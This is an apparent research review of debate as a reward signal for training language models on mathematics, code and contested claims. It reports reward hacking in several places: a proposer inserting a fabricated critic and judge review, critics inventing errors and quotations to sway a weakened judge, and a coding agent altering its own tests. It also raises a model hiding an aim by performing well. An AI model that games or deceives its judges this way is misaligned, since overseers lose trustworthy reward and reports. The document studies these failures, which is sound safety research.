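The proposer reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters might be left and that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, giving 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The proposer also added an invented review to its solution, in which a critic found no flaws and the judge agreed. The real judge approved the answer and called the reasoning sound, even though its own explanation placed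 letter 9 last and the proposer had placed it first.

Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and then held steady. The MCC was stable for much longer than under the single grader. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits.

Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of the run and the proposer for about the first 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies.

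| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single grader | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate with one critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Ground truth | 77.3% | 1 |

Training with the ground-truth reward scored 77.30%, compared with 74.74% for debate and 72.63% for the single grader. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 percentage points between the single grader and the ground-truth reward, or about 45% of the gap.

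### Why holding the peak matters more

A gain of two points is small, but it assumes that the developer stops the single-grader run when accuracy is highest. Finding that point requires ground truth, which isn't available on the tasks that need a model judge. The developer can see the reward, but it keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so a developer who trains too long with a single grader gets a worse model without warning. With debate, the stopping point matters much less.

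A developer could have people check a sample of answers at intervals, if people can judge the task. But at this level of accuracy, a sample of 500 answers has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to locate the peak.

In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues give another reason to care about hacking itself. A coding agent might discover that it can earn a reward by altering the tests its program must pass. If training rewards this often enough, the agent might learn more generally that the end justifies the means. They consider preventing such lessons the main purpose of debate training, but their mathematics experiment didn't test whether it does so.

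Another result suggests that tricks for fooling the judge carry over easily from one problem to another. The model did much better on training problems than on validation problems when the reward was the ground truth, but the difference was much smaller with a model judge. Training on only a fifth of the data widened the gap a lot under the ground truth and only a little under the single grader. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, the proposer could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, and the trick would work on nearly all the others.

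### A weaker judge

In the main set-up, the judge can often solve the problem itself. To make it rely more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. They then compared a single grader, a debate with one critique, and a debate in which the proposer also wrote a rebuttal.

The weakened judge performed worst when grading alone, better with a critique, and best with both a critique and a rebuttal. The proposer's accuracy improved in the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy almost matched the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference, which the researchers think is because that judge was already performing well enough.

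Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often by inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed when it read only a critique. The proposer attacked the critic in its rebuttals, using emphatic and accusatory language, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides. A false objection may mislead the judge less when the proposer can answer it, even if the answer is overblown.

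According to the paper's abstract, reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model in training). Wang questions whether the gap between the two models is the cause. In a comparison planned in advance, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge about six times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against one about five times its size. If a larger relative size advantage protected the judge, the smaller model should have taken at least as long to fool its judge as the larger model did, but it did so 3.5 times sooner.

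How badly a judge was eventually fooled depended more on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training. Among three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the share of wrong answers approved by the weakest rose 85% of the way from its starting level to 100%, while the strongest judge's share rose 37% of the way.

With only 12 pairings, Wang can't formally separate the effect of the judge's own quality from the effect of the gap between the judge and the model in training. All but one of the judges in those pairings were also at least as large as the model in training, whereas the Google DeepMind judge was smaller. Weakening the judge doesn't settle the matter, because it also widens the gap. The answer matters to a developer who wants to keep one trusted judge for several generations of models. If the judge's own quality determines how fast it gets hacked, a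 stronger proposer won't necessarily hack it faster. If the gap does, each new generation makes the same judge less safe, and help from an opponent becomes more important.

### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

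At first, the proposer complied, though its solutions sometimes revealed that they were supposed to be wrong. One early problem asked for the smallest n for which n and the rounded-down values of its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different. The proposer showed that its method found no solution, then gave 1024 as its answer. The right answer is 4096. While checking the solution, the judge mistakenly recalled 1024 as the known answer, but it eventually ruled against the proposer.

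After training, the proposer's peak accuracy in each set-up was close to that of a normally prompted proposer, and its behaviour looked the same. Apparently, the proposer could earn approval more easily by solving the problem than by hiding an error. Debate kept its advantage over the single grader in these runs.

The misleading critic changed less. With the weakened judge, it kept reporting nonexistent errors, and the judge kept accepting many of them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a normal critic.

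The researchers consider this a mild test. A model easily unlearns an instruction in its prompt when following it lowers reward, and the single-grader proposer did so in only about a fifth of the run. A model that had acquired a hidden aim during earlier training might protect that aim by solving these problems correctly, and the experiment would not detect this.

### The critic fools the judge too

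In the preliminary runs that led to the word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A proposer that loses whatever it writes can't learn which answers are better. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. The researchers stated the limit in the prompt and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

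A short limit also blocks some useful objections along with the padding. The critique of the cubic with only one real root fitted easily into 100 words, but an explanation of a subtle error in a long proof might not. The researchers had to choose the limit from trial runs in which they could see accuracy collapse. On a task without ground truth, a developer would have to guess a limit or carry one over from mathematics.

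The critic's usual prompt told it to be honest and to concede when a solution was correct. It often did so early in training but rarely did late in training, when it behaved the same way under a second prompt that explicitly told it to argue against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, and these won a few votes but seldom a majority.

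The normal judge could also resist a bluff. In one transcript, the proposer had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence, and it correctly gave 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself by ruling out x = 1. The judge worked through that case, found that the terms 0, 1 and 2/3 do not form a geometric sequence, and approved the solution.

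A separate test suggests that the judge limits what even an honest critic can achieve. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using rewards based on the ground truth. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge seldom changed its verdict.

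### How solid the result is

The two-point advantage is based on eight training runs. The three single-grader runs differ only in their random seed. The four debate runs include one for each word limit and one with a different critic prompt. The ground-truth figure comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues pool the runs in each group after finding that the debate runs behaved similarly.

They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single grader's, but warn that the figure is overconfident. The calculation assumes every sampled answer is independent, although attempts at the same hard problem tend to fail together.

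The 45% figure is even less certain. If the ground-truth peak were at the lower end of its interval, 75.85%, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval, 73.69%, it would have recovered about 23%. The difference in how accuracy changes after the peak is easier to trust, because it is larger and is consistent with the fall in the judge's MCC.

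But slower training may explain part of that difference. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the training of two roles stable, and only half of each batch trains solutions. If the runs are equally long and a model changes in proportion to its learning rate, the debate proposer finishes about as far from its starting point as the single-grader proposer gets in the first quarter of its run. The single-grader proposer was already posing as the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through its run, so slower training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. This estimate is rough, and a single-grader run at the lower learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

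The runs with the weakened judge raise the same doubt. With a single grader, all of the training goes to solutions. That share falls to half with one critique and a third with a rebuttal, so the set-up with a rebuttal, which is the most robust, also trains solutions most slowly.

Debate also takes more compute, because it needs more training steps to reach its peak and each debate adds a speech that the judge has to read. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights, and giving each role its own weights would double the memory needed. Fixed critics, pairwise grading and step-by-step formatting take less compute than debate, but they did no better than the single grader.

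Finally, the experiment covers only competition mathematics and measures only final answers. The judge is instructed to rule on the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is faulty. A critic that finds a faulty step has therefore not shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In this respect, mathematics with known answers may be harder for debate than a task where the judge assesses the reasoning itself.

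### A similar experiment, with a less reliable judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The training problems were the harder ones in MATH, an older set of competition questions. In one version of the debate, the critic spoke once. In the other, the proposer replied and the critic then had the last word. In the baseline, which they call consultancy, the judge graded the solution with no critic, so it is what this report calls a single grader.

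The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate led to higher final accuracy than the baseline, but lower than training on the ground truth. With Qwen3-30B as its own judge, the results of the set-ups were hard to tell apart because that judge was almost perfect from the start.

The Llama judge became less reliable as training went on. In the longer form of debate, its accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. Sometimes the critic agreed with the proposer in its first speech and turned against the solution only in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

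| | Google DeepMind runs | Qwen3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the proposer at the start | Mostly within its reach at the start |
| Limits on the debaters | Critiques of up to 50–150 words, private reasoning unrestricted | All turns short, including private reasoning (768 tokens each) |
| Accuracy under the single grader | Rises, then falls | Rises |
| Accuracy under debate | Rises and holds | Rises further |
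| Judge under debate | Stable | Increasingly rejects right answers |

Kenton and colleagues think that MATH was too easy for Qwen3-30B and that this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning. If so, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to work within the limit. The Qwen3 runs were probably also too short to show a later decline. Wells and colleagues say a run costs about $250 for 100 steps.

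The results with the Llama judge come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. They describe their findings as signs of life. Both experiments suggest that a proposer can learn more from a debate than from a single grader, but only the Google DeepMind runs show debate preventing a collapse.

Both teams also found that the critic learns to win through how it argues as well as what it argues. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, because the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

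### Does it matter if the critic is dishonest?

Users see only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's bluffs matter only through their effect on the proposer.

That effect can be harmless even when the judge's verdicts get worse, because what the proposer learns depends on how differently the judge treats right and wrong answers. Wells and colleagues sample eight debates per problem and subtract their average reward from each one's reward, so a proposer that loses most of its debates still learns from those that score above average. The invented numbers below compare a lenient single grader with a judge influenced by a harsh critic, when 80 of 100 answers are right.

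| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 76 of 100 |
| Judge with a harsh critic | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 42 of 100 |

The second judge is wrong more often than it is right, yet the proposer gains twice as much from answering correctly as it does under the first. The MCC would also rise, from about 0.12 to 0.18. This may explain why accuracy kept improving in the Qwen3 runs while the judge rejected more right answers. It could also explain why the misleading critic in the Google DeepMind runs made the judge worse without holding back the proposer.

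The protection is limited because it depends on false objections persuading the judge less often than true ones. Once the critic wins almost every debate, right and wrong answers receive nearly the same reward. This probably happened in the runs without a word limit.

Dishonest critiques also make a training run harder to supervise. If the judge's approval rate falls on a task without ground truth, the proposer may be getting worse, or the critic may be getting better at deceiving the judge. The developer can't tell which from the reward alone.

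Using one set of weights for both roles, as the Google DeepMind runs do, creates a further risk. The bluffs disappear from the output, but the developer deploys the model that learned to write them. Kenton and colleagues worry that rewarding a coding agent for altering its tests could make it less trustworthy in general. By the same reasoning, rewarding a critic for inventing errors could affect how the model behaves outside the debate. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the model's mathematics answers, which would not reveal such a change.

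## Whether the gain needs a trained opponent, or only a critique or more computing

Many of the problems in these training runs, including bluffing and overlong critiques, come from rewarding the critic for winning. A developer could avoid them by prompting a separate model, which is not trained during the run, to write one critique of each solution. The grader would see that critique but no reply from the proposer.

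This intermediate position accepts the defenders' point that a grader judges better when another model has looked for mistakes, and the sceptics' point that this doesn't require a contest. Elasky and colleagues recommend this arrangement for labelling answers outside training. A model generates an answer, an independent critic checks it once, and the judge sees both the answer and the critique. In a training run, the proposer adapts to its critic, so it is less clear that one fixed critic would be enough.

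### Selection as a stand-in for training

In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined this question without training any model. The team imitated training by sampling many solutions to each question and favouring those that the judge scored highest. Because all the text existed before selection began, the team could apply selection to the proposer and the critic separately.

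For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. In the main runs, the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model. It read each exchange and, without reasoning first, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

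Best-of-n selection means drawing n solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. The team calculated the result directly. In a pool of N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution with rank r is selected with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks higher than the given one, and the second is the chance that all of them rank lower. With 50 solutions, the top one is chosen 2% of the time at n = 1, about 18% at n = 10 and about 33% at n = 20.

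The critic's selection instead favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The team first calculated each solution's average score under the critic's selection, then applied the proposer's selection to those averages and measured how often the selected solution was right. This is the max-min formula with an adjustable strength of selection on each side.

The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F that the model had to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts. A full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model and costs about $500 per question, plus $3 for judging. Without rebuttals, a tree takes only about 2,550 calls.

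This is cheaper than training a model as capable as Sonnet, but one question costs about $500, twice as much as 100 steps of training Qwen3 (about $250). However, the team could reuse each tree for every combination of pressures, which a training run doesn't allow.

### The critic helped without trying harder to win

When the judge graded alone, stronger selection on the programming problems raised its approval and lowered the proposer's accuracy, the usual pattern of reward hacking. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a critic countered the over-fitting on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The judge approved fewer solutions there, and the selected solutions were more often right.

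Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques then added almost nothing to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task, compared with using an unselected critique. The general pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 more questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right.

This may be partly because selection depends only on how the solutions rank. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.6 after an average critique and a wrong one scores 0.4. If harsher critiques lower these scores to 0.3 and 0.1, the judge's approval of each falls by at least half, but the correct solution still ranks first.

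Harsher critiques mattered on some questions. Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming problems because it favoured critiques that gave a specific input on which the program failed. One of these problems asks for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives the right answer for the problem's one example.

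A weak critique tested the case N = 2, M = 1, got 6, and noted that this matched the formula. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. A stronger critique got 4 for the same case, and the score fell to zero. The right answer is 5: one step to the first end point, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other end. The stronger critique had therefore found a real counterexample to the formula but miscalculated its value, and the judge, which had no room to reason, accepted the critique anyway.

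On another programming problem, even the best critiques only raised the possibility that the program's search method could skip the cheapest option. The program worked on every example in these critiques. Stronger critic selection made the proposer less accurate on this problem.

The team doesn't rule out that a stronger critic could help. The estimates become noisier as selection pressure rises, because strong selection depends on a few extreme critiques. On programming problems with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also under strong selection pressure, but the team couldn't tell whether the effect was real.

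### One critique or fifty

Even the unselected critic in this experiment uses more than one critique, because each solution's score is an average over all the critiques sampled for it and any rebuttals. A follow-up analysis, posted in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's results, found that averaging the judge's scores across critiques had a large effect, while keeping only the harshest of the same critiques had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals.

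Averaging scores over many critiques can make a judge much more accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a right solution scores 0.1 higher than a wrong one on average, but each score varies with the critique, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the judge reads one critique of each solution, the right solution scores higher only about 59% of the time. If each solution's score is averaged over 50 critiques, the right one scores higher about 95% of the time.

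The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues collect don't provide this benefit, because all eight follow the same critique. They even out differences in how the judge reads that critique, but not chance differences in quality between critiques. A training run can compensate to some extent, because it averages over thousands of solutions and a noisy reward mainly slows learning. But a developer who adds one fixed critique to each solution shouldn't expect the full gain that Arcadia Alignment measured.

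### Why a fixed critic may have failed in training

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about frozen critics. In preliminary runs, they tried frozen critics accessed through an API and, separately, letting debates end in a draw. Both did about as well as the single grader or worse, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is "essential". They report this in one sentence, without figures, and don't name the critic model.

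Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between selection and training. Arcadia Alignment selected solutions to each question separately, so a trick that worked on one question had no effect on the next. In training, the proposer can reuse a trick on every later problem, and only a co-trained critic can learn to expose it.

Selection is also much weaker than training. Best-of-n can make a solution at most n times as likely, so at n = 20 a trick that appears in one solution in 1,000 would appear in at most one in 50 of those selected. In the Google DeepMind training runs with a single grader, one trick spread to almost every solution. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may be needed only once the proposer starts to exploit the prompted one. In some of its runs with a critic, accuracy had begun to bend downwards at the highest pressure, which may be an early sign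 of such exploitation.

The critics may also have differed in quality. Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than the models that judged it, but Google DeepMind's proposer was slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems when training began. If the frozen critic was no better, its critiques could add little to the judge's own assessment. Elasky and colleagues found no gain when the critic classified answers no better than the judge did. Training may have made the co-trained critic better than the judge. If this explanation is right, a developer whose critic was already strong enough wouldn't need to train it.

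These differences don't fully explain why Kenton and colleagues report no benefit from their critic. A critic that the proposer eventually learns to exploit should still help at first and delay the decline. Theirs may have been too weak from the start, or too quick to object to right answers.

In their results, the co-trained critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run, so a critic might need some training against the proposer and the judge, but not for the whole run. However, the researchers did not report testing a fully trained proposer against the original critic. Freezing the critic after the first quarter would help to settle this, as would using a strong fixed critic under the same word limit.

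If a fixed critic worked, developers could also devote all of the training to producing solutions. The evidence that critiques improve a model's judgments is considerably stronger than the evidence that the critic must learn during training. But the only reported trials of a fixed critic in a full training run against this kind of judge failed, so developers can't assume that a fixed critic will work.

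### When a rebuttal is useful

Full debate also includes the proposer's reply, and experiments that add or remove this reply give different results. Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's first. In the three pairs of models that had gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The table gives the judge's macro-F1. The scores for one critique are calculated from the published differences.

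| Task and models | Single grader | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Removing the rebuttals changed no pair's score by more than 0.02. For the two weakest judges, more of the correct verdicts involved some checking by the judge itself after a full debate than after one critique (31% versus 16% for gpt-oss, and 53% versus 25% for Qwen3-4B). The extra checking made little difference to their scores.

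Sometimes the extra speeches made the judge's verdict worse. In some debates between the larger Qwen models, the proposer and the critic agreed that a program was right, and the judge approved the program after reading only the critic's first speech. After reading the whole debate, the judge made up its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and rejected the program.

Arcadia Alignment found larger effects. Adding a rebuttal improved the proposer's accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. In the Google DeepMind runs, a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened but otherwise made no difference. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's did with one critique, but fell about as fast. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that how fast the judge's MCC falls may matter more for the proposer's accuracy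 than how high it is.

The critic's instructions and incentives probably account for much of the variation. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and it seldom objected to a right answer, so the proposer had few mistaken objections to correct. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbids the critic to concede, so it attacks even right solutions. Its critics also had no private reasoning, and they often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them in front of the judge before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to doubt them. Google DeepMind's critic learned to attack because it was rewarded for attacking, and the weakened judge believed its bluffs.

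A reply therefore seems most useful when the critic objects to everything and the judge can't tell which objections are sound. Training a critic to win tends to produce that kind of critic, so the null result from Elasky and colleagues is weak evidence about whether rebuttals help in training. They also leave that question open.

The Lean result fits the requirement that a debate end in a claim the judge can check. Arcadia Alignment told the critic to look for lemmas that don't exist in Lean's library, and told the proposer to defend itself by stating each lemma's actual name and form. The judge couldn't look anything up or run the proof. With rebuttals, its approval rose while accuracy fell, probably because it accepted confident statements it couldn't test.

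### A second advocate

A critique requires extra computing, which might by itself account for some of the benefit. One way to test this is to add a second speaker that doesn't respond to the first.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included two such comparisons. The researchers trained Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. They tested it on 433 questions with two possible answers and averaged the results over different stages of the debaters' training.

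| What the judge reads | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy separating debate from consultancy appeared even when neither side saw the other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. Either the debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge ignored their refutations.

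Training against an opponent still changed how the models argued. The debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training, while the consultants quoted about 70% fewer, although the consultants' change was barely significant. Judge accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved but showed no trend as the consultants improved.

The researchers also tried a GPT-4o judge that had no such fine-tuning. Debaters that won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned to please the original judge in particular. Training with an opponent may therefore discourage models from exploiting a judge's weaknesses, even when the opponent's replies have little effect on any single verdict.

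On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues doubled consultancy differently, by having two consultants each write a program and defend it without seeing the other's work. The judge ruled on both programs. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, not a significant change. For the smaller pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

The second consultant helped in 2024 because it had to defend the opposite answer, so the judge always read a case against the first consultant's answer. When two consultants each defend their own program, both may be wrong, and neither has a reason to mention the other's mistakes. In these experiments, the judge benefited from reading a case against the answer, and a second speech in favour of an answer didn't replace it.

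### Longer thinking, other formats and votes

A developer could also give the extra computing to the proposer. Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet 4.6 write new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This improved accuracy on programming problems, grid puzzles and Lean proofs. Debate still did better on the first two, but the extra thinking did better on Lean proofs.

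The comparison does not fully equalize computing. The thinking budget matches the length of one exchange, but scoring each solution in the longest debates takes up to 1,000 exchanges. A developer could also use both methods, since thinking improves the solutions in the pool and a critique helps the judge choose among them.

The team also tried giving the judge more computing. On the programming problems, they let the Qwen judge reason before its verdict and sampled it eight times for each exchange. This made the proposer more accurate in the setup where the judge graded alone, but it hardly changed the other results, and debate kept its lead. The critiques came from a stronger model than the judge, and the judge's extra reasoning didn't make up for that difference.

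Kenton and colleagues tried two changes to the single grader in full training runs. In one, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. Instead, the proposer hacked the judge faster than under ordinary grading, because the judge chose between solutions partly on features unrelated to correctness.

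In the other, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than under ordinary grading and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics. Both changes aimed to make the judge's work easier without an opponent, and both failed, though neither exactly matched the amount of computing that debate uses.

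In majority voting, a developer samples many solutions and keeps the most common answer, so no judge is needed. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that multi-agent debate does no better than such a vote, but their finding, like a later theorem by Choi and colleagues, concerns discussion without a judge. A comparison closer to the question here comes from the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's experiment, in which selecting solutions by their scores after critiques beat majority voting by about 20 points.

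The choice of questions probably favoured critiques over voting in that comparison. Sonnet 4.6 answered most of them wrong more often than right, and a vote fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Voting would compare better on easier questions. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it is little help in choosing between two research plans.

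### An opponent or an average

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that averaging can sometimes provide most of the benefit of an opponent. It uses a game from the original debate proposal, made small enough for the players to calculate their best moves. The judge is a small neural network that has to classify a picture from four of its 36 cells.

In consultancy, a player who sees the whole picture names a class, such as "7" for a handwritten digit, and shows the judge the four cells that best support it. The player's only goal is to win the judge's approval, whether or not the class is right. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells to try to lower the judge's confidence in the named class. The main measure is how often the player names the right class, which corresponds to the proposer's accuracy.

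In the first part of the experiment, the judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. The researchers varied the players' skill from choosing cells at random to playing perfectly. As consultants became more skilled, the class they named was right less often on all six sets of pictures, by 3 to 23 points. They had found unusual combinations of cells that misled the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at perfect play it was 5 to 23 points higher than consultancy's.

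Debate hardly improved on an unskilled player who presents random cells. Such a player does best by choosing the class that the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, which amounts to an ensemble of the judge with no opponent and no selection of evidence. Debate between equally skilled players never beat this ensemble by more than 2.9 points. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the player away from the rare combinations of cells that mislead the judge, and they see little sign of the extra power that complexity theory predicts.

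In the second part, the judge kept learning from the cells the players chose, and it could see the class the player had named. Consultancy then did about as well as the best version of debate. On handwritten digits, the player was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 94.1% in debate. On pictures of clothing that the researchers had altered to defeat simple classifiers, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. Debates with four alternating turns did worse than both consultancy and the best version of debate.

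The frozen judge is closer to the Google DeepMind runs, where debate mostly prevented a decline and raised the peak only a little. If the comparison holds, training the judge during the run could be an alternative to an opponent. That training would need reliable labels, which the image experiment had but developers lack on the tasks that call for a model judge.

Evidence on this from language models is sparse. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training debaters through self-play while also training their judge. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that work found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the result doesn't show whether training the judge explains the lack of a significant gain.

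The image game also leaves out what a critique does for a language model. Its players reveal evidence but make no arguments, so they can't save the judge any reasoning in the way the critic did by pointing out that a cubic had only one real root. The ensemble works because a few random cells usually provide some correct information about a picture. A few random lines from a long proof or a book may not help a judge decide whether it is right, so with text a developer has to find something better to average over. The follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's experiment found that averaging over many critiques works well, but that still requires a critic.

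## Whether the results carry over to tasks without a checkable answer

Researchers have mostly tested debate on tasks where a program can mark the answers, which are the tasks that least need a model judge. No program can decide whether an essay is well written, whether a research plan deserves a year's work, or how to weigh one value against another. Kenton and colleagues point out that even in coding, tests don't cover everything users want, such as code that is easy to maintain.

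They chose these tasks so that they could measure accuracy, but on such tasks the critics could often point to an error that the judge could confirm, such as an impossible value of E or an input on which a program fails. Elasky and colleagues regard transfer to less checkable tasks as a hypothesis, and Kenton and colleagues call it the most critical question their training experiment leaves open.

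### Why debate might help more, or less

A single grader scoring a research plan out of ten may rely on a general impression, which fluent writing can improve. A critic can instead give the judge a specific objection to assess, such as that the sample is too small to detect the expected effect. The judge also doesn't need to work out a final answer, as it may have to in mathematics, because a faulty step in a plan is itself a defect.

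Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objectively correct answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering. In one of their mathematics debates, the judge exposed a bluff by working out three terms of a sequence, but it would have no such calculation for testing a claim that a research question is "unimportant".

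True objections are also less informative on tasks without a checkable answer. A critic attacking a correct proof has to quibble or invent an error, but every research plan has real weaknesses, so a critic can attack a good one without saying anything false. The judge then has to decide how much each weakness matters, which is much of what makes the task hard.

### A proposal with a hidden confound

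Suppose someone proposes testing whether stories about honest characters make a language model lie less. The plan is to fine-tune one copy of a model on 10,000 such stories and another on 10,000 ordinary stories, then measure how often each lies. The proposer expects the first copy to lie 15% of the time and the second 20%. Later in the plan, the proposer mentions that a recent AI model will write the stories about honest characters, while the ordinary ones will come from an old public collection.

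The two sets of stories therefore differ in authorship as well as honesty, and the difference in authorship could produce the same result. A single grader might easily miss this confound because the plan includes a comparison group and the relevant details are several paragraphs apart, but a critic can explain it in two sentences.

The judge can confirm from the plan that the stories have different authors, but not how much this matters. If stories by a recent model reduce lying by four percentage points whatever their subject, the honesty theme accounts for only one of the expected five points. If they reduce it by half a point, the experiment is still informative. To estimate the effect, the judge would need to know the results of similar experiments, or at least have a good sense of how fine-tuning usually affects models.

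The judge would also need information about how easily the researchers could fix the flaw. Here they could have the same model write both sets of stories, so an experienced reviewer might approve the plan with that change. Whether the proposer should still lose most of its reward depends on whether the developer wants to reward promising ideas or finished designs. The judge's instructions have to specify which, because the critic can't settle it.

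Suppose the critic instead objects that the honest stories are 10% longer on average. This is also true and easy to confirm, but it probably matters much less than the objection about authorship. A judge that can't estimate the size of either effect may penalise the plan equally for both. The proposer can reply that earlier studies found no effect of authorship, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would have to look up those studies. Access to past results might help this judge more than another round of debate.

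### Contested claims about facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on questions that judges could not settle by calculation. The researchers selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. They could cite both reliable and misleading sources, but the judges could not open any of them. Half of the 68 people recruited as judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of vaccines and masks.

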